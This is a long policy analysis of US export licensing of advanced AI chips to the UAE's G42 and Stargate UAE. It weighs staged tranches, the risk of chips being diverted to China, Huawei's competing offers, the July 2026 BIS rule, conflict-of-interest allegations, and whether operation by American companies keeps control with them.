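The November tranche would fill a data center of about 100 megawatts, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). That is 2% of the 5 gigawatts planned for the campus. The Middle East Institute memo called the sale modest but valuable as the legal mechanism for a much larger buildout.

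The tranche was large in computing power, though. Based on Bloomberg's figures from May 2025, each chip in the deal would equal at least 3.3 H100s. At that rate, 35,000 chips equal about 115,000 H100s, more than twice what the Biden rule would have allowed the whole country through 2027. One percent of the tranche would be about 1,150 H100s, above the threshold of about 758 in BIS's remote-access rule for Chinese customers. A first tranche that kept the damage tolerable would have to be far smaller, perhaps too small to be worth building a data center for.

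The protection from staged releases weakens with each delivery, because the chips already delivered stay in the country. After three years of clean reports and full shipments, Washington would have as much at risk as if it had approved everything on the first day. Stopping the next tranche would not affect the chips already installed, which a dishonest operator could keep renting out.

### Evidence before a larger tranche

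A company that has never run a large cluster of restricted chips has no record of doing so properly. A first tranche lets it build that record with a limited number of chips.

Hussain suggested that the UAE could report on the status of its chips from one shipment to the next, while tracking devices showed where the chips were. US officials would then weigh the number of chips bought against the number of suspected diversions to China when deciding how many to send next. Hussain would count only diversions of American chips, not separate Emirati dealings with China over older Chinese chips.

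The proposal doesn't specify how many diversions should lead to smaller shipments. It also relies partly on the UAE's own reports, and the UAE would have a reason to report fewer problems if each report meant receiving fewer chips. The trackers would reduce the reliance on those reports, at least for chips that leave the building.

A clean report should be more reassuring when the checks are more likely to catch violations. In a hypothetical case, officials see a 20% chance that a company will serve barred customers. If their checks would catch half of such cases, finding no violations in the first tranche should lower that estimate to about 11%. If the checks would catch only one case in ten, the estimate should fall only to about 18%. Whatever the starting estimate, a clean record from weak checks reveals little because dishonest companies would usually pass them too.

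A company that plans to cheat might behave well with 35,000 chips in order to get 300,000. Good conduct with a small delivery is therefore better evidence of competence, such as accurate inventories and working access controls, than of what the company will do once it has all the chips it wants.

When the Commerce Department announced the approvals in November 2025, it said that BIS "is engaging with the companies" about the security and reporting requirements and would monitor compliance on an ongoing basis. The present tense suggests that some details were still under discussion. The department did not say that the results of this monitoring would decide the next approval.

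In G42's case, officials had little time to gather evidence. Only a "first batch" of unstated size had reached the company before BIS lifted the licence requirement in July 2026, according to Just Security, and the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE were not yet running. Officials may have learned something from Core42's older clusters, but they can't have learned much about how G42 would run the new campus.

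The planned total also grew before there was any evidence to judge. Washington first intended to approve about 100,000 chips a year for the UAE and later raised this to 500,000, according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales For US Projects In UAE* (2025). The increase came out of negotiation, months before the first licence under the agreement.

### The next tranche as a reason to comply

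A recipient that expects more chips has something to lose by breaking the rules. The UAE has already changed its behavior for this kind of reward. G42 promised to unwind its ties with Huawei before it got its partnership with Microsoft. In October 2025, American companies received their licences after the UAE made concrete investment plans.

According to the same Bloomberg report in NDTV, the UAE would match the chips it received under the accord with investment in the United States, dollar for dollar, and the timing of later licences would depend partly on how its investment plans developed. If this account is accurate, officials could check the matching investment before approving each tranche. The White House's published wording is looser and would make such checks difficult.

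In all of these cases, the UAE or G42 did something visible, such as selling shares, removing equipment or announcing an investment. An operator has to keep barred customers off its machines every day, mostly out of sight. The record is encouraging because it shows that the UAE will spend money and cut business ties to get chips, but it is weaker evidence that the hope of more chips will keep an operator following the rules when nobody is checking.

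The incentive is strongest when most of the chips are still to come. It would disappear with the last delivery in a fixed series unless the recipient expected to need replacements, which it probably would because AI chips age quickly.

### Would refusal push Gulf buyers toward China?

In May 2025, David Sacks, the White House adviser who championed the Gulf deals, told Fox Business, "If we reject them, we're going to drive them into the arms of China" (*Trump's AI czar says it's 'very important' to partner with Middle East*). He predicted a "Huawei Belt and Road", a reference to China's program of building infrastructure abroad. Reuters reported that he said in Riyadh the same month that the United States could manage the security risks without blocking the spread of its chips.

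Sacks was arguing against refusing to sell the chips. Under a staged release, buyers still get the chips, but more slowly, so his argument applies only if they would turn to China while they waited.

Huawei offered AI chips to customers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, according to a July 2025 Bloomberg report carried by Advisor Perspectives (2025). It proposed selling a few thousand of its older Ascend 910B chips, along with remote access to a better system inside China. Huawei had closed no deals at the time of the report. Parties in the UAE had shown no interest, though one person described talks with the Saudi government's data and AI authority as advanced. Even 5,000 chips would have been only 1% of the yearly number in the leaked UAE terms, and the 910B was at least a generation behind Nvidia's chips.

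American officials drew opposite conclusions from this offer. Those who favored the deals wanted to move quickly, before Huawei could sign up customers and later send them more chips. Others took the small offer as proof that Washington had time to wait and could use Nvidia's dominance to demand stronger security conditions.

Chinese supply was the main point in dispute. A senior US official estimated that Huawei could make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while demand inside China exceeded a million. ChinaTalk concluded that every chip China sent to the Gulf would leave one fewer at home. The estimate left out 2.9 million pieces of 910B silicon that Huawei had obtained from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, so Huawei may have had more than 200,000 chips to sell. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, warned Congress not to take "too much comfort" in the low output, because China had global ambitions.

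Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its better 910C chips in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* (2025). If it succeeded, that total would only slightly exceed one year of the leaked UAE quota. The chips would also be less powerful than the US chips in the quota, and Chinese buyers would get them first.

By late summer 2026, after more than a year of trying, Huawei had no confirmed sale of Ascend chips abroad, including in the Gulf, according to The Next Web's *Huawei bid to build Egypt’s AI data centres, and Washington is scrambling*. That August, it bid to supply Egypt with 2,008 chips, which together had roughly the capability of a few hundred top Nvidia processors. But most were from its newest line, whereas a year earlier it had offered the Gulf only an old model.

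Sacks could fairly point to Egypt as a place where American companies had shown little interest and Huawei stepped in. The State Department responded by asking Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft to prepare a rival offer. *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington* (Lee, 2026) reported that in September Egypt announced a 200-megawatt data center built on Nvidia technology. Egypt chose Nvidia for its first large site even though the American companies arrived late, which suggests that a delay of some months does not necessarily lose a customer.

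The UAE's history also fits badly with Sacks's prediction. Washington began requiring licences for chip exports to the UAE in 2023 and approved them slowly. During those years G42 removed Chinese hardware instead of buying more, hoping to get American chips. A permanent refusal might have had the effect Sacks feared, but nobody has tried one.

China is active in the region, but mostly in areas other than AI chips. Lee counted dozens of agreements since 2018 between Chinese technology companies and partners in Saudi Arabia and the UAE, many of them for surveillance and smart-city systems. The largest with a published value was a $206 million joint venture. In September 2026 Saudi Arabia chose the Chinese developer MiniMax for an Arabic AI model, according to a headline in Al-Monitor's *China holds its ground in Middle East AI race* (2026). Chinese models can run on Nvidia chips, as DeepSeek's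 do, so selling American chips to the Gulf does not by itself keep Chinese AI out.

On this evidence, the officials who wanted to wait were right about 2025, but their case gets weaker as Huawei's output and its export models improve.

### Supporters of staging and supporters of sales

Many people who want the Gulf to have American chips don't specifically favor delivering them in stages. Sacks told Fox Business in May 2025 that the deals had "extensive security requirements" and a matching investment rule. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Congress that an approved American operator would have to run the data centers. Conditions like these could apply just as well to a single large sale.

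By March 2026, Sacks was calling the fear that chips sold to the UAE would end up in China "bogus". He said Iran would not be bombing Emirati data centers if they were serving China (Combs 2026, *UAE's use of American GPUs makes US tech a 'dominant standard'*). This is a poor argument, because the data centers that Iran is known to have damaged in the UAE belonged to Amazon, and attacks on them don't show who G42's customers are.

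Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, doubted that smuggling was a large problem because the racks weigh tonnes and are hard to haul away. But Combs also reported that the Justice Department had just charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two others with diverting "massive quantities" of AI servers to China. A court has not yet ruled on the charges.

Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute takes a position between these camps. He supports large sales and accepts security requirements, but he wants the Commerce Department to publish those requirements and define the time between approval and delivery. Hussain also favors looser restrictions on the UAE, partly because Emirati money can help pay for American data centers. Unlike Sacks, he wants the volume to rise or fall with the UAE's conduct.

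The most skeptical argument for going slowly came from the unnamed officials who wanted to use Nvidia's dominance as leverage. They worried that large exports could benefit Beijing, and they saw delay as a way to get better terms before the chips left. Their argument supports bargaining hard at the start, but not necessarily a long series of tranches.

### What the arguments assume

The case for staging depends on three assumptions: that officials see violations, that they can refuse the next tranche, and that refusal would hurt the recipient. The incentive argument needs all of them, and a simple inequality shows how they combine. A recipient that thinks only of its own gain will comply if

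p × q × V > G

Here p is the chance that officials detect a violation, and q is the chance that they then refuse more chips. V is how much more those chips are worth to the recipient than the best it could buy elsewhere, and G is what it would gain by cheating. If p and q are both one-half, V must be more than four times G. If p, q or V is close to zero, the other two hardly matter.

The other two arguments depend on weaker assumptions. A small first tranche limits the loss even if the recipient would not mind being refused more chips, provided that officials notice a violation and stop deliveries. Evidence is useful only if the checks can find violations and officials are still free to act on what they learn.

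Hussain expected Washington to draw up a list of approved Emirati companies and then adjust their shipments. BIS published such a list in July 2026 but stopped deciding on each purchase by the companies on it. Until G42's approval comes up for renewal in April 2027, BIS can amend the list but has no next tranche to hold back. The original argument still holds for Humain, which still needs a licence for every purchase.

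A US refusal to deliver more chips would probably hurt the UAE. Lawfare described American chips as critical to the country's ambitions and noted that G42 planned tens of gigawatts of data centers worldwide. Hussain pointed out that the UAE has no other supplier of high-end chips.

That last point makes it hard to combine the incentive argument with Sacks's. If Gulf buyers could easily turn to Huawei, threatening to refuse them chips would have little effect, and if they could not, refusal would be unlikely to drive them to China. The two arguments are compatible only if conditions change over time. The threat works while Chinese chips are scarce and inferior, and Washington should settle its security terms before that changes.

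## Two objections: too little security and too little certainty

Some critics of staged release say that China could get access to American chips in the Gulf no matter how slowly they arrive. Others say that nobody can plan a data center around a supplier that approves chips one batch at a time. Addressing one objection usually makes the other worse, since stricter checks tend to mean longer waits.

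### Security terms that some officials found too thin

Some of the first critics worked in the Trump administration. According to the Bloomberg report in NDTV, they thought Washington had got too little in return for raising the planned quota fivefold, particularly on China. They also believed that the May 2025 accord lacked detailed security conditions. Delivering the chips in tranches does not fix that, because officials cannot judge whether G42 has earned more chips if nobody has written down what it must do with the first ones.

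In mid-2025, Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* listed what outsiders did not know: what rights Washington would have over the use of the chips, what compliance information it would receive, what physical and cyber security it would require, who could log in remotely, and what penalties would follow a violation. Most of this is still unknown, although BIS's November 2026 rule answers part of the question about remote access.

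Unpublished terms may still be strict. A G42 spokesperson told Semafor that the company had built its safeguards to "meet and exceed license conditions" (*G42 leans on security in US chip talks*, 2025). *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026) reports that Talal Al Kaissi, the chief executive of Core42, argued that the July 2026 rule would strengthen security and called some of the commentary on it inaccurate. But both speak for companies that want the chips, and outsiders can't assess a promise to exceed conditions they can't read.

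G42's history shows why the exact wording of a divestment test matters. In 2024 the company gave up its Chinese investments, including shares in ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. Control of those assets then moved to a new investment vehicle, according to Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals*. Sheikh Tahnoon, G42's chairman, also controls that vehicle. G42 could therefore pass a test that required only that it sell the shares, but fail one that covered every company under the same control.

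A more serious allegation is that G42 passed technology to Huawei that China later used to improve two of its missiles. The Financial Times revealed the 2022 US intelligence assessment that made this claim, according to Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026). G42 called the allegation false and defamatory. If the assessment is right, counting chips would not detect another such transfer.

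Some evidence also supports staging. In October 2025, Semafor thought G42 had few security upgrades left to offer because its protocols already met industry standards. Four months later, G42 announced a new framework for controlling American chips (The Circuit, *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips*, 2026). So the company did have room to improve, and it acted to reassure Washington before most of its chips had arrived.

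### Critics of the July 2026 rule

Staging depends on individual approvals, which BIS removed for G42 when it let the company buy chips without a licence until April 2027. Much of the criticism that followed is therefore an argument for restoring them. Andrew Leber, Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Sam Winter-Levy argued in Just Security that BIS had relaxed the controls significantly and that it was "unclear what the United States got in return".

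Two House Democrats, Sydney Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks, made a similar complaint in a letter (Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove, 2026). They wrote that the Commerce Department had offered no evidence that the UAE had fully ended its technology cooperation with China. They asked which changes in Emirati conduct had persuaded the department and requested the text of any US-UAE agreement on export controls or diversion, so good enough answers might satisfy them.

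Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, put more weight on the UAE's standing. The UAE belongs to none of the four international groups that coordinate their members' export controls. In an August letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), she wrote that every other country in Country Group A:5 belongs to at least one. She described the UAE as a longtime hub for moving controlled goods on to China and the Middle East, and cited a Politico report that the administration had overruled its career staff.

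Her point about membership matters less for AI chips than for other goods, because the move to A:5 did not by itself lift the licence requirement for chips. Joining the four groups also would not reveal who rents G42's machines.

Warren also asked whether the department had analyzed the risk that organizations linked to China's military or intelligence agencies could gain access to G42's chips. This question is more relevant, and the department could answer it by releasing its analysis, or a summary if the evidence is secret.

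### The Trump family's business with the UAE

Warren called the July decision corrupt. Il Foglio reported that entities linked to Tahnoon bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025. MGX, the Abu Dhabi investment company whose licence applications BIS has promised to review favorably, later made a $2 billion investment using World Liberty's digital currency. Warren's staff counted at least ten later policy decisions that benefited the UAE, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (2026).

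The official response, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), was that Trump's children manage his assets in a trust and that there are "no conflicts of interest". BIS head Jeffrey Kessler testified that he had not discussed export restrictions on the UAE with World Liberty or the president's family. ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) noted that the rule contains no evidence that the dealings influenced it. The order of events is a reason to investigate but does not show causation.

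A clean compliance record would not end this dispute, because the accusation is against the officials who approve the chips. Staging could even prolong it, since each tranche requires another decision that critics can distrust unless officials publish their reasons.

### Objections to building in the Gulf at all

Some critics object mainly to where the computing power would be, so no inspection result could satisfy them. A week before the May 2025 agreement, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East*, warned that the United States could come to depend on the region for computing power as it once had for oil. They also argued that sales to the Gulf would reduce the supply for American companies, which already could not get all the chips they wanted. Even if Washington allowed sales only to American companies operating in the Gulf, each company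 would feel pressure to follow its rivals there for cheap energy and capital.

They would still have allowed some sales. American companies could have built some data centers with partners such as G42 if they kept their largest operations out of the region. Emirati companies would have received only enough chips to train models a generation behind the best. G42 could not have earned more chips through good behavior, as it could after a first tranche, because its allowance would have grown only as the best models improved.

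Chris McGuire, who led chip export policy in the Biden White House, objected to the July 2026 rule on similar grounds. According to Il Foglio, he argued that the rule would worsen the chip shortage, slow AI development in the United States and give the country its first real competitor as a computing hub. He also called the UAE a back door for China, the only one of these concerns that an inspection could address.

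Warren has made both kinds of objection. In May 2025 she and seven other Democratic senators called the Gulf announcements a "breathtaking rollback" of export controls, according to Export Compliance Daily's *More Democratic Lawmakers Criticize US AI Deals With UAE Saudis* (2025). In February 2026 she asked the Senate to call for reversing the decision, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Van Hollen, Kim, and Slotkin Push for Vote on Senate Floor* (2026). But she also sponsors the Chip Security Act, which would make the Commerce Department require security mechanisms for advanced chips. These mechanisms would do some good even if the exports she opposes went ahead.

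Mohammed Soliman gives the main reply. In his Middle East Institute memo, he described a "compute marathon" with China, in which total computing power decides who leads. On this view, data centers in Abu Dhabi add to the American total.

Whether chips sent to the Gulf reduce computing capacity in the United States depends on whether chips or electricity are scarcer. If American companies have chips but no electricity to run them, the Gulf's power plants let them use chips that would otherwise sit idle. If chips are scarcer, each one sent to Abu Dhabi leaves one fewer for Texas. As of July 2026, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had recently warned that the chip shortage had no immediate solution, which supports McGuire's argument for now. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy add that the American power shortage is largely a permitting problem, and that Canada, Australia and the Nordic countries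 have spare energy.

The objection also gets stronger as the campus grows. G42's first 35,000 chips would hardly make the UAE a rival to the United States, but Just Security reported in mid-2025 that the finished site could hold 2.5 million chips, while the largest AI cluster then in operation had 200,000.

Just Security also suggested that Washington reduce this risk by making later tranches depend on equal progress in building data centers in the United States. The GAIN AI Act, which Warren introduced with the Republican senator Jim Banks, would instead require chip companies to give American buyers first priority before exporting to countries of concern, a group in which Warren includes the UAE. Either measure would partly address McGuire's objection, but G42 could then follow every rule and still not get its chips because of a permit dispute in Virginia or a large order from an American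 competitor.

### Slow approvals and an unreliable supplier

After the May 2025 announcement, American companies waited about five months for their first licences under the deal, and G42 waited six. During the summer, technology executives and investors were still waiting to learn whether the exports would begin, Middle East Eye reported, citing The Wall Street Journal. By October, some UAE officials were already frustrated with the pace, according to NDTV.

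The Biden administration's 2023 restrictions had already halted or delayed flagship projects and frustrated Gulf policymakers who preferred American technology, according to *Trump's AI thaw*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations. Chinese companies stepped in with AI platforms that had few or no limits on their use. Even without Huawei's chips, Chinese software and services could spread while American hardware was delayed.

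Security does not explain all of the delay. Rachel Ziemba, a risk analyst, suggested on her blog in October 2025 that the administration might just have "bandwidth issues", Semafor reported. Warren later complained that BIS had reportedly stopped issuing timely licences while also failing to enforce key rules (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Presses Trump Administration*, 2026). If she is right, Gulf buyers waited longer without a more careful review. Concern about security is no reason to defend a delay in which officials check nothing, and more staff would help with both licensing and enforcement.

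G42's response to the delays suggests that it had not given up on American suppliers. While it waited, it built computing capacity in the United States, where it needed no export licence, and formed ties with AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm. All three are American chipmakers, so G42 became less dependent on Nvidia but still depended on the US government. This may show confidence in the United States or just a lack of alternatives. If G42 simply lacked alternatives, the damage from US unreliability would appear only once another country could supply comparable chips.

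The July 2026 rule spared companies on the approved list most of the waiting. Steptoe, a law firm, still advised exporters to be careful when deciding whether a shipment needed a licence. The rule also ended the uncertainty about G42's start date, but it set a fixed end date.

### Borrowing against access that expires

Even if G42 fills the campus's first 200 megawatts before its access lapses in April 2027, it has no assured supply of chips for the other 96% of the planned capacity. A lender would care about this because a data center without chips earns almost nothing.

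A hypothetical loan gives a sense of the cost. A bank lends $1 billion for a building that will be ready after the deadline. It sees a 10% chance that the chips never come, in which case it would recover only half its money. If X is what the borrower must repay when all goes well, the bank breaks even, before ordinary interest, when

0.9 × X + 0.1 × $500 million = $1 billion

This makes X about $1.056 billion, so the risk adds nearly 6% to the cost of the loan. If the chance of losing access is 30%, the risk adds about 21%. The smaller risk would make the campus more expensive, and the larger one might prevent parts of it from being built.

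No lender has publicly cited the April deadline as a reason not to lend, so the effect on G42's financing is an inference. Soliman came closest to making this point in his memo, where he warned that regulatory delays can erode the return on an investment because a new generation of AI chips soon surpasses the last.

The war with Iran makes the effect of the deadline harder to see, because it gave investors more obvious reasons than an export rule to avoid Abu Dhabi in 2026. Foreign investors had treated the Gulf as unusually stable until the attacks "shattered that assumption", according to CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*. Gary Wojtaszek, who runs the data center company Pure DC, told CNBC that nobody would commit new capital at scale until conditions settled, as reported in Developments Today's *Physical risk is intruding on the AI infrastructure boom*.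 The Next Web expected insurance, anti-drone defenses and stronger buildings to add to costs.

The UAE may also not need cautious lenders. The main sovereign funds of the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar manage close to $6 trillion, according to Winston Ma. He wrote in April 2026 that the war would not make the region's governments abandon AI infrastructure. Months later, Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues reported in *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war* that the richest Gulf states were still going ahead with their plans.

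There is also a case for leaving this risk with the Emirati state, which can make G42 follow export rules when a foreign bank can't. The state's national security adviser chairs the company, and a sovereign fund owns part of it. If public money pays for the buildings, the state would lose money from a violation that it is best placed to prevent, which is how staging is meant to work.

The argument fails if G42 loses its chips for a reason other than its own misconduct. The Emirati government can prevent misconduct by G42, but it can't stop the US government from changing its mind or adopting a new definition of a "U.S. company".

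The deadline also applies to fewer chips than the size of the campus suggests, because most of the chips would go to the American companies on the list under the leaked terms, and those companies have no end date. The deadline is therefore less of a risk to a lender if a G42 building has Oracle as its tenant than if G42 means to fill it with its own chips.

### Publishing the requirements

Soliman calls for published requirements and a defined delivery time, which would help with both complaints. The requirements would cover physical security, cybersecurity and leaks of technology to restricted countries, and the timeline would let chips arrive when a building is ready.

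He makes the case mostly on behalf of companies that need certainty before they invest, but critics of the security terms would gain at least as much. They could see whether the requirements cover G42's affiliates, how often G42 must identify its customers, and who verifies the answers. A lender could learn from the same document what might cut off the supply of chips.

Other supporters of the deals want formal terms too. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from a Georgetown University research center, calls for formal oversight and one consistent framework in place of separate deals. Lawfare suggested adding conditions unrelated to chip security. Washington could make continued access depend on limits on Gulf investment in Chinese AI and chip companies, or on Gulf governments replacing Chinese cloud services with American ones. The Emirati government's online services platform, for example, runs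 on Tencent's cloud.

The department can publish detailed security conditions, as BIS did for foreign data centers in its January 2025 rule. Some details should stay secret, such as a building's layout or a monitoring system's settings, but the department could still publish what a recipient must do, who checks it and what happens after a failure.

A more plausible reason for secrecy is that publishing the terms would reduce officials' flexibility. In mid-2025 Just Security expected that officials who disliked the deals might try to slow approvals, add conditions or reopen the terms. While the terms are unpublished, they can do that quietly, and officials who favor the deals can quietly relax the requirements. Publishing the requirements would make both harder, which is a good reason to do it but perhaps also why it hasn't happened.

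### Which disagreements staging could settle

Staging can settle a dispute only if the people involved would accept the results of a tranche as evidence. Some security critics probably would. If the department published its tests and G42's results on the first 35,000 chips, Kamlager-Dove and Meeks would have much of what they asked for. A bad result would be just as useful, because G42 could no longer rely on its own description of its safeguards. A series of timely decisions would also give Gulf buyers a reason to trust the process.

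McGuire objects to creating a rival computing hub, and no number of clean reports would resolve that objection. Successful staging would worsen the problem he sees, since each good result would send more chips to Abu Dhabi. Staging also can't show whether the Trump family's business affected an approval, which is a matter for investigators, and it doesn't reduce the threat from Iranian drones.

The length of each approval is a harder problem because security critics want short approvals and lenders want long ones. A five-year approval would make G42's buildings easier to finance but give officials fewer natural occasions to review the company. A nine-month approval would force an early review but leave builders uncertain. Published requirements would reduce that uncertainty, but US officials would still have to decide how often G42 must show that it meets them.

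## Whether reserving most chips for US companies keeps control with them

Supporters of the Gulf deals often answered worries about China by pointing to the reported split, under which US companies would get 80% of the chips. This argument has some merit, because an American company that runs a data center decides who can log in, and US courts can punish it for letting in the wrong users. But in Abu Dhabi the company would work in a building that an Emirati company built and use Emirati power. The other 20% of the chips would also be enough for a very large cluster.

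### What Sacks and Lutnick said

David Sacks said American cloud companies would own and operate the "vast majority" of advanced chips in the UAE, according to NDTV. The Oman Observer's *Is Trump trading away America's tech future?*, an early report on the talks, used the same phrase, citing three people.

A few weeks after the May 2025 announcement, Howard Lutnick told lawmakers that allies could buy AI chips "provided they're run by an approved American data center operator". An approved American company would also have to run the cloud service connected to the data center.

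Sacks described where most of the chips would end up, and he allowed for G42 to own and run the rest. Lutnick's condition applied to every sale to an ally, but it did not require American ownership. G42 could have bought chips on Lutnick's terms if, for example, Oracle ran them.

The Commerce Department's approval for G42 that November may have met Lutnick's condition. The department did not mention an American operator when it announced the approval, but the unpublished requirements could include one. The July 2026 rule, whose text is public, does not contain the condition. It allows G42, Core42 and the Emirati armed forces to receive and run chips without an American company. Unless a private agreement imposes the condition, Washington dropped it within about a year.

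### Who owns and who runs Stargate UAE

The partners in Stargate UAE announced in May 2025 that G42 would build the cluster and that OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. Nvidia would supply GB300 systems and Cisco would provide network security, according to SoftBank Group's *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE* (2025). Neither that release nor OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* names the owner of the chips.

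G42 is paying for the buildings, according to the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center*. Its subsidiary Khazna is developing the site, according to Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025). The best public estimate of who owns the chips is from the research group Epoch AI, whose *OpenAI Stargate UAE* listed them in November 2026 as "likely" owned by G42 and used by OpenAI.

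| Role | Company | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Host | G42, through Khazna | SoftBank Group; Semafor |
| Owner of the chips | Probably G42 | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Operator | OpenAI and Oracle | SoftBank Group |
| End users | OpenAI, and probably Emirati agencies and businesses | Epoch AI; Oracle's chairman, in the partners' release |

If Epoch AI is right, an American company would operate the chips in the campus's best-known project but would not own them. The project would therefore meet Lutnick's condition but not fit Sacks's description.

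It is also unclear which side of the 80/20 split the cluster belongs on. TrendForce, a market research firm, estimated that a GB300 server with 72 chips draws about 140 kilowatts, according to Gulf Today's *UAE to build the world's largest set of AI data centres* (2025). For the first 200 megawatts, that gives:

200,000 ÷ 140 ≈ 1,430 servers

1,430 × 72 ≈ 103,000 chips

This is almost exactly G42's reported share for one year. If the split is by owner, the first phase would use up that share. If it is by operator, the cluster counts as American, and G42 could buy another 100,000 chips that year to run on its own. Epoch AI describes the reported agreements as allowing "G42 and/or Oracle" to acquire 100,000 chips a year, which doesn't settle whether the split is by owner or operator.

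At TrendForce's rate, the full gigawatt would hold about 500,000 chips, which G42's share would take five years to supply. The actual number would be lower because newer chips draw more power. But Epoch AI expects the full gigawatt to be running by January 2028, and G42 probably could not own all the chips by then and stay within the leaked terms, so either another company will own some of them or nobody is enforcing the share.

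The operators could change too. OpenAI has pulled back from other Stargate sites abroad, and the campus has reportedly stopped using the Stargate name for its first phase, according to Fattah and colleagues. OpenAI told them it was making good progress in the UAE. If OpenAI left, any chips G42 owned would stay at the campus.

### What an American operator controls

A data center's operator controls who uses the chips and how, which the guards at the door cannot do. If a company in Singapore asks to rent 5,000 chips in Abu Dhabi, the operator checks who owns the company, opens an account, sets limits on it and logs its use. If the customer turns out to be a front for a Chinese laboratory, the operator can close the account in minutes. The operator also chooses the software, installs the updates and decides which of its staff get administrator passwords.

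An American operator also has its headquarters, executives and most of its money within reach of US law, so investigators can demand its records and prosecutors can charge people who break the rules. The part 744 restrictions apply equally to exports to G42 and to Oracle, but the US government would find it much harder to punish G42, an Emirati company chaired by the UAE's national security adviser, than Oracle, which is based in Texas. The main threat the US can make against G42 is to cut off chip sales.

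Patel and colleagues thought diversion to China unlikely partly because American companies would run or use most of the computing power. Besides the 80% reserved for American companies, they counted chips run by "firms like G42" as safe because they considered G42 closely linked to those companies. A reader who doubts G42 would have to exclude those chips from the safe share.

American operators can also be fooled. Patel and colleagues pointed out that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made most of the silicon for Huawei's Ascend chips, on orders from Sophgo, which they described as a shell company. TSMC had strong legal reasons to avoid this, and more time to look into each customer than a cloud company renting out chips by the hour.

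OpenAI's position is more awkward because it takes money from the region whose computing it would police. Fattah and colleagues reported that Gulf state-backed investors are significant backers of the company. Lee (2026) reports in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* that OpenAI signed agreements with the Abu Dhabi government, sovereign investment institutions and energy companies in November 2026. Regional funds were also reportedly discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. There is no public sign that these ties have affected how OpenAI treats customers or security. Still, an operator might hesitate to report a suspicious Emirati customer to Washington while seeking billions of dollars from that customer's government.

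### What stays with the host

At full size, the campus could use electricity equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). No tenant could generate that much power itself, so whoever controls the supply can shut down the chips but cannot redirect them to another customer.

The Emirati state also decides where the campus is and how to defend it. The Straits Times reported that Emirati officials have been adding missile interceptors and jamming equipment to the plans since the Iranian attacks. American companies may well influence these decisions, but they can't install air defenses around Abu Dhabi themselves.

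The host's guards control the doors, and Emirati law applies to everyone inside. The state could refuse a visa to an American security engineer, or order local staff to hand over a server. No published text gives the campus a special legal status that would prevent this.

In 2025, US negotiators seem to have treated the site as a separate risk that an American operator would not remove. The New Arab's *US-UAE multi-billion dollar AI data campus deal not finalised* cites two unnamed sources who expected US controls to ban Chinese technology at the site and restrict the employment of Chinese nationals there.

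Physical access can also undermine the operator's software. Patel and colleagues noted that someone with such access can easily make a chip report a false location. They also worried about theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. An advanced model's weights fit into a few terabytes, so a thief could carry them out on a few drives. An American company that runs its best models in Abu Dhabi risks losing their weights as well as the chips.

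Just Security raised a more drastic possibility in mid-2025, that Gulf governments could "try to seize control of the chips" if the deals went badly. The UAE would have strong reasons not to, because it would probably lose its supply of new chips, and seized ones would age quickly without spare parts or support.

How drastic a seizure would be depends on who owns the chips. The UAE would have to take an American company's property if they belong to Oracle. But if G42 owns them, it would still have the servers even if Oracle closed its accounts and sent its engineers home. Winston Ma, the New York University professor, warned that without commitments from American cloud companies the Gulf's projects could become "high-tech real estate with empty servers", but the servers at Stargate UAE would be full if Epoch AI is right about who owns the chips.

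The July 2026 rule also makes it easier for chips to change hands after they arrive. The licence exemption covers transfers inside the UAE between parties on the approved list, as well as imports. Read literally, this lets Oracle sell its servers in Abu Dhabi to G42, or to the Emirati armed forces, without a BIS licence, as long as no part 744 restriction applies. Licences issued before July may forbid such sales of the chips they covered. For later imports, the American share could be 80% on the day of delivery and lower a year later.

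### A fifth of how many?

G42 would reportedly get 100,000 chips a year. One year's share would make a very large cluster, with half as many chips as the largest AI cluster had in mid-2025. Epoch AI expects the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE, which would hold about that many chips, to have the computing power of about 253,000 H100s. That is five times what the Biden rule would have allowed the whole UAE over three years.

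Nor does a fixed percentage stop the number from growing. In an 80/20 split, G42 gets one chip for every four that American companies import:

G42's chips = American companies' chips ÷ 4

If Microsoft, Oracle and the others brought in 2 million chips in a year, G42 could have 500,000 and still hold only a fifth of the total. Each new American project would raise the Emirati allowance. The reported fixed total of 500,000 chips a year prevented this, but the July rule contains neither that total nor the percentages.

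A chip count also doesn't reflect how powerful each chip is. If American companies brought in 400,000 older chips in a year, each as powerful as one H100, and G42 bought 100,000 new ones, each four times as powerful, G42 would have 20% of the chips but half of the computing power. The gap would probably be smaller in practice because American companies also want new chips, and the leaked draft covered only the most advanced ones.

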